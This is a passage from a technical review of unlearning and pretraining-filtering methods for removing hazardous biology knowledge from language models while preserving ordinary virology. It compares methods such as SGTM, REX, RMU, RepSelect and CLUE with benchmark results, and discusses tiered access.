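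SGTM was also about as hard to undo as filtering. With further training on a mixture of biology and other text, the SGTM model needed 92 million biology tokens to reach the unfiltered model's level, compared with 85 million for the weakly filtered model and 13 million for an unfiltered model treated with RMU.

### Moving knowledge into removable experts

SGTM must be in place before a model learns the target knowledge, so it can't be used on a model that is already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to existing *mixture-of-experts* models. In these models, each layer contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Two of the three models in the paper have 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token.

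REX first finds the eight experts in each layer whose use increases most on hazardous text compared with general text. It adds copies of these experts and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, general text updates only the original experts, and the router learns to send hazardous text to the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the rest. Authorised users can receive a version with the copies restored.

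These are the scores, in per cent, before and after targeting hazardous biology. Unusually, the study reports the neighbouring subjects separately, as an average over MMLU's ten biology and health subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | Biology and health | Other MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83.2 → 32.4 | 86.9 → 66.9 | 81.7 → 79.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 → 29.6 | 88.7 → 68.2 | 84.4 → 83.2 |
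| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9 → 33.6 | 81.5 → 59.8 | 73.1 → 70.3 |

The neighbouring subjects lost 20 to 22 points, roughly a third of their margin above guessing, while the others lost at most three. When the target was hazardous cybersecurity, the four computer science subjects lost 15 to 23 points. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that the damage is local and general ability is safe, but the local damage is what matters to a medical student using the model.

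The abstract reports that MMLU changed by less than three points on Qwen3.5, but that figure compares the model with and without the copied experts, after the other steps have already lowered performance somewhat. Measured from the original model, the overall score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

A control experiment suggests that much of the loss was avoidable, at least in the short term. The researchers applied the same light RMU to the original Intern-S2 model, without moving or deleting any experts. This lowered the WMDP biology score to 33.3%, nearly as far as REX did, but biology and health scores fell only from 88.7% to 85.8%.

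This looks much better than RMU's results from 2024, when virology fell to the level of guessing, but the average doesn't rule out the same failure. The ten subjects make up 15% of MMLU, or about 2,100 questions, and only 166 of those are on virology. If virology alone had fallen from a typical score of 57% to the 25% expected from guessing, the average would have dropped by 2.5 points, close to the actual drop of 2.9. The figures therefore cannot show whether RMU preserved virology knowledge on a modern model or reduced it to guessing and preserved everything else.

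RMU did much more collateral damage on Gemma 4 than on Intern-S2. A separately tuned run on Gemma 4 lowered biology and health to 60.4%, about as far as REX did. That run gave the retain term a weight of 4.45, compared with 350 on Intern-S2, and pushed the forget activations four times as far. The models have activations of different sizes, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a method's collateral damage is not fixed.

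REX damages neighbouring subjects, but its removal withstands later fine-tuning better than RMU alone. Jin and colleagues gave every model the same 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, with life-science material left out. On Intern-S2, the model with RMU alone rose from 33.3% to 81.0% on WMDP biology, almost back to the original score. The model with REX rose to 55.0%, because the copied experts were still in place during fine-tuning and much of the returning knowledge went into them before they were deleted. The neighbouring subjects also recovered part of their loss, rising from 68.2% to 76.8%.

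It is unclear how much neighbouring knowledge must be lost for a removal to last. The hazardous texts were scientific papers full of ordinary biology, while the general texts were educational web pages with no special emphasis on biology, so the copied experts could easily have ended up storing ordinary facts that appear mainly in papers. Adding ordinary virology to the general texts would test this.

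### Changing entanglement on purpose

Filtering and SGTM change what a model knows. In their causal test of entanglement, however, Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM only to vary how closely a model ties biology to everything else, and they kept the removable weights after training.

The researchers trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, using ordinary training first and then SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They took each model's final-layer activations on about a thousand passages per domain and measured how far apart the domains were, using three statistics. On all three, more SGTM separated biology further from the other domains. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models are closer to two groups than to an even scale.

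The adjacent subjects also moved away from biology, but only about two-thirds as far as the general subjects. They moved slightly away from the general subjects as well, although the training treated both groups the same way. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause, because medical articles contain biology that isn't labelled as biology.

They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without telling the methods how the model had been trained. Two were RMU and the weighted form of gradient ascent. The other, *weight divergence regularisation*, continues training on the retain texts while pushing the weights away from their original values θ₀:

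L(θ) = CE(θ; retain) − λ · √(average of (θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²)

It uses no biology text at all, and relies on the retain texts to preserve everything except biology.

The comparison holds forgetting constant at a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology, which increases perplexity by about half. The table shows how much smaller the damage was in the least entangled models than in the model with no SGTM:

| Method | General subjects | Adjacent subjects |
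|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times smaller | about 4 times smaller |
| RMU | about 4 times smaller | no clear order |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times smaller | slightly smaller |

With weighted gradient ascent, the two groups of models differed clearly, and the adjacent subjects benefited as much as the general ones even though no unlearning run used texts on them. This is the best evidence so far that unlearning could do less damage to a medical student's subjects if a developer trained the model differently. With weight divergence, the averages were in the expected order but the margins of error overlapped. This method uses no data on the target, so it may benefit little from having the target clearly separated from other knowledge.

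The results for RMU fit the pattern least well. On general subjects, one lightly separated model did as well as the most separated ones. On adjacent subjects, the curves for the six models mostly overlap. Wybitul and colleagues point out that RMU did very little damage in any of these models, about a hundred times less to general subjects than weight divergence did, and that differences this small may be impossible to measure. They do not conclude that entanglement is irrelevant to RMU, but the experiment gives no evidence that separating biology protects adjacent subjects from RMU, the method that researchers most often use against hazardous biology.

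The texts and unlearning algorithms were the same for every model, so the result shows that unusual texts alone don't explain the damage to knowledge of subjects close to the target. But Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that training with SGTM may change other properties of a model besides its entanglement.

Two such properties seem likely. The models may differ in where they store biology, as well as in how much it overlaps with other subjects, because SGTM is designed to gather biology into a small set of weights. The most separated model had also probably learned less biology before unlearning began. When Shilov and colleagues trained a model with the same settings, it had a compute penalty of 85% on biology before they deleted anything. The unlearning experiment measures every change from each model's own starting point, so a rise of 0.4 may not represent the same amount of lost biology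 in a model that had learned little of it. Entanglement is still a likely cause, given the large difference between the groups, but it may not be the only one.

Simpler features of training may also matter. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* found that models unlearned facts better when they had learned them from several paraphrases, and that removing a single fact learned from a longer passage was difficult. Hazardous facts in a scientific paper are likewise surrounded by harmless ones.

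### The price of deciding early

Filtering adds little compute if a developer is going to train a model anyway. In *Deep Ignorance*, it added less than 1%. But moving the boundary between ordinary and dual-use virology requires a new training run. The runs for that study were done under a $476,000 computing contract, and the models were still weaker than other open models of similar size. An unlearning run costs far less, and a developer can try several boundaries on the same model.

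SGTM and related methods could make the choice less stark, since one training run can produce both a full model for approved researchers and a reduced one for the public. In the standard version, the full model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. When Shilov and colleagues let the target text update more of the shared weights, the full model's penalty fell to 30%. After deletion, the penalty was 88%, close to the weak filter's 95%. Approved researchers would still get a model noticeably weaker at biology than ordinary training could have produced.

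Anthropic has described another method in this family, GRAM, which keeps different kinds of knowledge in separate modules to control who can use them. The company has not applied it to any of its Claude models or tested it at the scale of the most capable ones. It also says some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

The small size of the models limits most of this evidence. The Wikipedia models have 254 million parameters, and researchers could compare them only by how well they predicted text. Biology made up nearly 4% of that text, which is probably far more than the share of hazardous material in a real training set. The removable weights have less to learn from when the target material is rarer. However, as models grew, SGTM leaked less and token filtering became more effective, so results from small models do not necessarily overstate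 how well the methods work.

Labels may limit the specificity of filtering more than scale does. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could filter effectively if they lowered its threshold, although it then caught more harmless text along with more of the target. In a field like virology, much of that harmless text would come from the parent and sibling subjects. A classifier trained on medicine as a whole cannot distinguish a lecture on how influenza spreads from a paper that a developer wants to withhold, so someone with expertise in virology would have to define that distinction before training begins.

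## Making removal after training more specific: comparisons of methods

Most developers who want to remove dual-use virology already have a trained model, and few can afford to retrain it on filtered data. Researchers have tried to make removal after training more specific by controlling which texts the retain set contains, which representations the removal disturbs, which weights change and what the altered model learns to imitate. These methods can be compared fairly only when they remove the target knowledge equally well.

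### Protecting the nearest neighbours

Adding ordinary virology to the retain set to protect it can restore the hazardous knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove. Unlearning often makes a hazardous answer less likely by damaging something the model also uses for ordinary biology. Training on ordinary biology then repairs the shared part, which makes the hazardous answer more likely again. For this reason, Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles as WMDP's retain texts.

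Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, saw such a reversal when they tried to remove hazardous cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B with circuit breaking. Accuracy on the target facts fell, then abruptly recovered during the same run. They attribute the recovery to the retain set, which contained web pages about computing.

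Leaving close texts out has its own cost, because the subjects at greatest risk then have no protection. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, the researchers found that retained examples close to the forget set suffered most, so they kept the whole retain set but drew the close examples more often. Before training, they rank all N retained examples by their distance from the forget set inside the model. Each example then has a sampling weight of

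w = 1 + β · max(0, 1 − rank / (α·N))

where α is the share of examples that count as neighbours and β is the extra weight for the closest. If β were 2, the closest example would come up about three times as often as a distant one, and the advantage would shrink steadily to nothing at the edge of the neighbourhood.

They tested this on facts about real people, with a method that uses reinforcement learning to penalise the words that carry the target fact. The scores measure overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100:

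| Training algorithm | Target facts recalled | Neighbouring facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| PPO, equal weights | 24.0 | 61.6 |
| PPO, neighbours weighted | 23.7 | 67.7 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 22.1 | 65.3 |
| GRPO, neighbours weighted | 22.6 | 71.1 |

Under both algorithms, the weighting prevented about a quarter of the loss on neighbouring facts, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable. The comparison is fair because forgetting was almost the same with and without the weighting.

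However, the average score for forgetting combines two opposite changes. Recall fell on direct questions but rose on prompts designed to draw out the target facts indirectly, from 26.8 to 32.5 with PPO and from 31.5 to 34.0 with GRPO. Retain texts close to the target may have restored part of it in a form that direct questions miss, but the study does not test this.

The weighting takes very little compute because the model processes the retain set only once before training, and the ranking hardly changes afterwards. Deciding which texts belong in the set is harder. For facts about people, a neighbour is simply another person, but for virology an expert would have to judge which nearby texts are safe to reinforce. NEDS, which trains on neighbouring facts from a knowledge graph, requires the same judgement. A retain set can also contain only a sample of ordinary virology, and Dolgova and Stich's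 theory predicts weaker protection for facts outside the set.

### Leaving shared representations alone

Other methods try to avoid the damage in the first place. Sondej and Yang start from the way training computes a weight change. For one token at one layer, the change is the product of two vectors, the incoming activation a and the gradient g, which carries back the error from the output. For two facts, the similarity of the changes is therefore

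cos(change₁, change₂) = cos(a₁, a₂) · cos(g₁, g₂)

If two facts produce similar activations and similar gradients, a step that removes one will also weaken the other. In a small Llama model, the change that would remove "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the change for Spain and Madrid, and about 0.08 with the changes for more distant facts. Sondej and Yang describe this as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly as Paris. But they compared only the directions of the changes and did not measure how much the model forgot about Madrid.

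Their method, CIR, finds the main directions p₁, p₂, … that activations share across the forget texts. Before computing the weight change, it removes the part of each activation that lies along the average activation, and then the parts that lie along these directions:

b = a − (a·m)·m

a_specific = b − Σ (b·pᵢ)·pᵢ

Here m is the average activation, rescaled to length one. CIR treats the gradients in the same way. In the geometry of nested nouns, a child concept is its parent plus a refinement, and CIR is in effect an attempt to act on the refinement alone. It identifies the shared part by how common it is, without using a tree of concepts. If nearly all the forget texts are about viruses, the general idea of a virus will count as shared and won't be removed. A hazardous theme that runs through most of the texts would also be kept, for the same reason.

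A model that fails a test may still hold the knowledge in a recoverable form, so Sondej and Yang measured accuracy after further training on related facts. They stopped CIR when its loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Under the same limit, neither GradDiff nor circuit breaking lowered accuracy on the target by more than one percentage point. Even when Sondej and Yang let the loss rise by 3% for those two methods, CIR reduced accuracy on hazardous biology 80 times as much as the better of them. The ratio is so large partly because the other methods barely lowered accuracy. The CIR run on 112 biology facts took 251 seconds on one GPU.

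A successor, which Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, introduced, weakens the shared directions instead of deleting them:

a′ = a − Σ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ) · (a·vᵢ) · vᵢ

Here λᵢ is the strength of direction vᵢ, and λ_min is the strength of the weakest direction on the list. RepSelect removes almost all of the strongest directions from the weight change and leaves the weakest unchanged. In Llama-3.2-3B, the strong directions correspond to words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks". An introductory virology course uses the same words, so there is good reason to expect RepSelect to preserve knowledge of ordinary virology.

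It is less clear that the remaining directions are specific to the hazardous texts. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the forget texts varied about 4.3 times as much as the retain texts along the strongest directions, but only 1.4 times as much along the weakest directions analysed. By this measure, the strong directions distinguish the two sets better. But the strong directions also account for much more of the variation in ordinary text, so avoiding them should still reduce damage, even if the remaining directions are not specific to the hazardous texts.

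RepSelect did much better than five older methods, including RMU, NPO and GradDiff, when each was stopped at the same small shift in the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. After further training on related facts, the original Llama-3.1-8B gave the tokens of the correct hazardous-biology answers an average probability of 16.8%. The figure was 3.3% with RepSelect and above 11% with every other method. MMLU fell only from 64.0% to 63.8%.

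Even a drop of 0.2 points could include a loss of about 17 points in virology, if no other subject changed. Methods that do equal damage to the prediction of Wikipedia text can also do different amounts of damage to exam knowledge. In a separate test in which the original model scored 71.3% on MMLU, RepSelect scored 61.4% and 49.4% under the two loosest limits, while the older methods stayed between 68% and 72%.

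RepSelect also takes less time than the older methods, mainly because it needs less tuning. Each run takes 5 to 20 minutes. Sondej and colleagues compare this with a median of five hours for the older methods, which covers a search over 30 settings at about ten minutes each.

The removal task in both studies was narrower than in Li and colleagues' work. Both used forget texts made of short sentences that paraphrase the benchmark's own questions, three for each question, whereas Li and colleagues used whole research papers and tried to remove a field. Sondej and Yang found that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage, and they note that existing forget sets for biology consist mostly of harmless text. Some of the harm to virology in older experiments may therefore have come from the contents of the forget set. But a hundred or so facts cover far less than a whole branch of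 virology. Sondej and Yang estimate that covering hazardous biology properly would take orders of magnitude more facts, which experts would have to write.

### Pushing the target's representations away

CIR and RepSelect work around the overlap between target and neighbours. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, instead try to reduce it before or during the removal. Their training term, CLReg, compares the representation z of a forget text with that of a paraphrase, z⁺, and that of a retain text, z⁻. Up to a constant factor, it is

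L = −log σ((cos(z, z⁺) − cos(z, z⁻)) / τ)

where σ is again the logistic function and τ sets how sharply the loss responds. The loss falls as the forget text moves towards its paraphrase and away from the retain text. A developer can add the term to most existing unlearning methods, at the cost of 34% to 49% more running time.

Adding CLReg to SimNPO separated the representations, lowering a standard entanglement measure from 20.2 to 5.9 in Llama-3-8B on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. Removal also improved, but the lower entanglement may not have caused this. Wybitul and colleagues raise this objection to all studies that change the algorithm, since a new algorithm changes much besides entanglement.

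Tang and Khanna partly addressed the objection with a two-stage experiment. They first separated the representations without training the model to forget anything, then ran an ordinary removal method from that starting point. With SimNPO, the combined score for forgetting and retention rose from 0.688 to 0.771. Training SimNPO for the same total time without the separation gave 0.734, so longer training accounts for more than half of the gain. With NPO, the score was 0.648 for the ordinary run, 0.654 for the longer run and 0.704 with separation, so nearly all of the gain came from the separation. These results agree with the evidence from models trained to be less entangled, and suggest that a developer can reduce entanglement somewhat in a finished model.

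### Choosing which weights to change

If a model stored dual-use virology in a few identifiable places, a developer could change the weights there and leave the rest alone. *Localisation* is the search for such places. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for parts of the model that serve only the target knowledge. It first finds the network of components the model needs for the forget set and the network it needs for the retain set. It then translates both into one logical formula that requires the forget network to fail and the retain network to keep working.

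A solver tries to label every component "keep" or "change" in a way that satisfies the formula. Some components can't be labeled consistently, because forgetting requires them to change but retaining requires them to stay the same. Chen and colleagues call these *conflict neurons*. The researchers first train the components that serve only the forget set to forget, then train the conflict neurons to forget and retain at the same time.

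Conflicts were common. When the target was hazardous biology and the retain set was a test of film-review sentiment, 44.1% of the neurons were in conflict and only 3.9% served the target alone. Judging whether a review is positive requires no biology, so much of this overlap probably reflects general language processing. Ordinary virology would presumably share even more neurons with the target.

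In one comparison, CLUE and the same forgetting loss without localisation produced nearly equal forgetting. With a retain set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 64.5% to 41.4% with CLUE and to 41.1% without localisation. The average on seven general tests fell from 62.4% to 49.1% with CLUE and to 38.5% without localisation, so localisation prevented more than two-fifths of the general damage.

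A loss of 13 points is still large, and the comparison leaves out RMU. In 2024, RMU lowered the same Zephyr-7B model's WMDP biology score to 31.2% while reducing its MMLU score by only one point. Chen and colleagues used different general tests, but Ko and colleagues found that RMU hardly affected two of them. CLUE looks precise compared with methods that do a great deal of damage, but this doesn't establish that it is more specific than RMU, the usual method for hazardous biology. None of CLUE's retain sets or general tests measures knowledge of ordinary virology.

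Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that it matters how one searches for the components to edit. Many methods look for the components with the greatest effect on the answer, but these may only convert a fact into words after earlier layers have looked it up. They instead looked for the layers where the fact first appears. For facts about athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read a player's sport from each layer's activations, and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then trained only those layers to change the sport the model associated with 16 or 64 athletes.

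The new answers carried over to multiple-choice questions much better than they did with other ways of choosing weights. On a separate set of general facts, the edits also caused slightly fewer errors on similar facts that should have stayed the same. Methods that traced effects on the output often did no better than changing the whole model, and sometimes did worse. But when Guo and colleagues changed the answers for every athlete in one sport, most choices of weights performed about equally well. That result is more relevant to a target like dual-use virology, which is closer to a whole category than to a list of individual facts.

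Their search also requires manual analysis. The classifiers work because there are only a few possible sports, and the general facts needed another technique. Knowledge of dual-use virology could not be sorted into a handful of possible answers in this way.

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) questioned the whole localisation approach. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), the study found that successful unlearning does not causally depend on changing the weights that localisation selects. Lee and Guo's groups disagree less than it seems, because both reject the idea that just any localisation method will do. The disagreement has been hard to settle because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, so researchers could only compare guesses.

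LACUNA avoids having to guess where a model stores knowledge by choosing the location in advance. The researchers continued training two open models on ordinary text mixed with details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a group could change only that group's weights. After using a method to unlearn three of the groups, they checked whether the weights it changed were the ones assigned to those groups.

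The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the right set ranks above a randomly chosen weight from outside it, so chance gives 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO was the most precise ordinary method, at 0.515, yet it had almost completely removed the addresses from the model's answers. Good results on questions are therefore almost no evidence that a method found the right weights.

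The researchers also gave GradDiff the true locations, and it scored 0.915, with the best combination of forgetting and retention. GradDiff was one of the two most damaging methods in the RippleBench tests, so this result suggests that precise localisation would be very valuable if anyone could achieve it.

LACUNA is a favourable case, however, because the facts to forget and the facts to keep are in different weights by design. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store knowledge so locally. The final tests also remove one kind of detail, such as email addresses, and retain another, such as birthplaces, because some methods forgot poorly in early trials when both sets contained the same kind. Removing dual-use virology from a model while keeping ordinary virology is harder, because the knowledge to forget and the knowledge to keep are so closely related.

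### Imitating a novice

All these approaches need someone to specify the target's boundary through texts. *Erasure of Language Memory* (ELM), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself as a classifier of what belongs to the target. It compares how the original model continues a text when a prompt describes the writer as a novice and when it describes an expert. Training then aims for these probabilities:

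log P_new(x) = log P(x) + η · [log P(x | novice) − log P(x | expert)] + constant

The method makes a word less likely if an expert would use it much more often than a novice, but not if both would use it equally often. The strength of the effect depends on η. The method changes the model's weights by adding small matrices to them, and further terms in the training loss protect other knowledge and keep the text fluent.

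Imitating a novice is attractive because the boundary between what is removed and what is kept can vary from word to word. But it works less well for nested concepts. Someone who is a novice about dangerous pathogens is probably a novice about ordinary virology too, so a model that imitates them could lose ordinary virology along with the dangerous knowledge.

Later comparisons are consistent with this concern. In CRISP's tests, ELM and RMU removed equal amounts of hazardous biology knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, but ELM did more than twice as much damage to knowledge of school and college biology. On Llama-3.1-8B, ELM removed less than RMU and still did more damage. CRISP is a rival method, and its tests may not have used ELM's best settings, but the gap on Gemma is too large to ignore. ELM is still a common baseline, but it no longer looks like the most specific method.

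### Whether the gains carry over

A better overall score can come from less damage, more forgetting or a trade between them. Tang and Khanna's results include all three. On both scales in this table, 1 is best:

| Benchmark | Base method | Forgetting, before and after adding CLReg | Retention, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | SimNPO | 0.91 → 0.97 | 0.67 → 0.70 |
| TOFU | GradDiff | 0.87 → 0.78 | 0.54 → 0.67 |
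| TOFU | UNDIAL | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.62 → 0.67 |
| MUSE, news | SimNPO | 0.45 → 0.88 | 0.48 → 0.42 |
| MUSE, news | GradDiff | 0.49 → 0.90 | 0.47 → 0.41 |

Adding CLReg improved the combined score in every row. On TOFU, SimNPO both forgot more and kept more, which is a real gain in specificity. GradDiff and UNDIAL also kept more knowledge on TOFU but forgot less, so weaker removal may explain part of their better retention. On the news articles, the models forgot far more but also lost more of what they should have kept, so the better retention of neighbouring knowledge on TOFU did not carry over. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, SimNPO with CLReg scored 0.674, about the same as RMU's 0.677. The study has no results for biology.

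How well RMU performs depends heavily on the test. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it cut accuracy on hazardous biology questions to near chance while lowering MMLU by about a point. In Sondej and colleagues' RepSelect experiments, it barely lowered the probability of the correct answers before reaching the limit on damage. These results are compatible because Sondej and colleagues set a much stricter limit, used different forget texts and measured how likely the model was to produce an answer, which is harder than picking one from a list. A developer who relied on either study alone could easily choose the wrong method for a different purpose.

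The neighbour-weighting result has the cleanest comparison, but it concerns facts about people. RepSelect has the strongest results on hazardous biology, but its checks on retained knowledge are too broad to detect harm to virology. The CRISP paper tested ordinary biology, where CRISP clearly improved on RMU, but did not score virology separately. A direct test would use each method to remove the same amount of hazardous biology knowledge, then ask the resulting models the same questions about vaccines, diagnosis and common infections.

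### Different models for different users

Every method will leave some damage, because dual-use virology and ordinary virology rest partly on the same facts. *Tiered access* limits who is affected. The public gets the altered model, and users the developer has vetted get one with fewer restrictions. Li and colleagues proposed this for virology researchers when they introduced WMDP.

Removal after training suits a scheme that gives only approved users the unrestricted model, because the developer still has the original weights and does not need to train a second model. SGTM's full model, by contrast, was weaker at biology than an ordinary one. The main work is running two versions, checking who qualifies and guarding the unrestricted one. The scheme also depends on the developer keeping control of the original weights, because once someone has published them, the developer cannot limit them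 to approved users.

Vetting works best for people whose need is specialised and easy to document, such as the staff of a virology laboratory. It does little for patients and nurses, who would use the public model. If a developer relies on tiered access to justify a broad removal, most of the remaining damage would therefore fall on people with ordinary questions. A medical school could apply on behalf of its students, but giving access to each large group brings the unrestricted model closer to general release.
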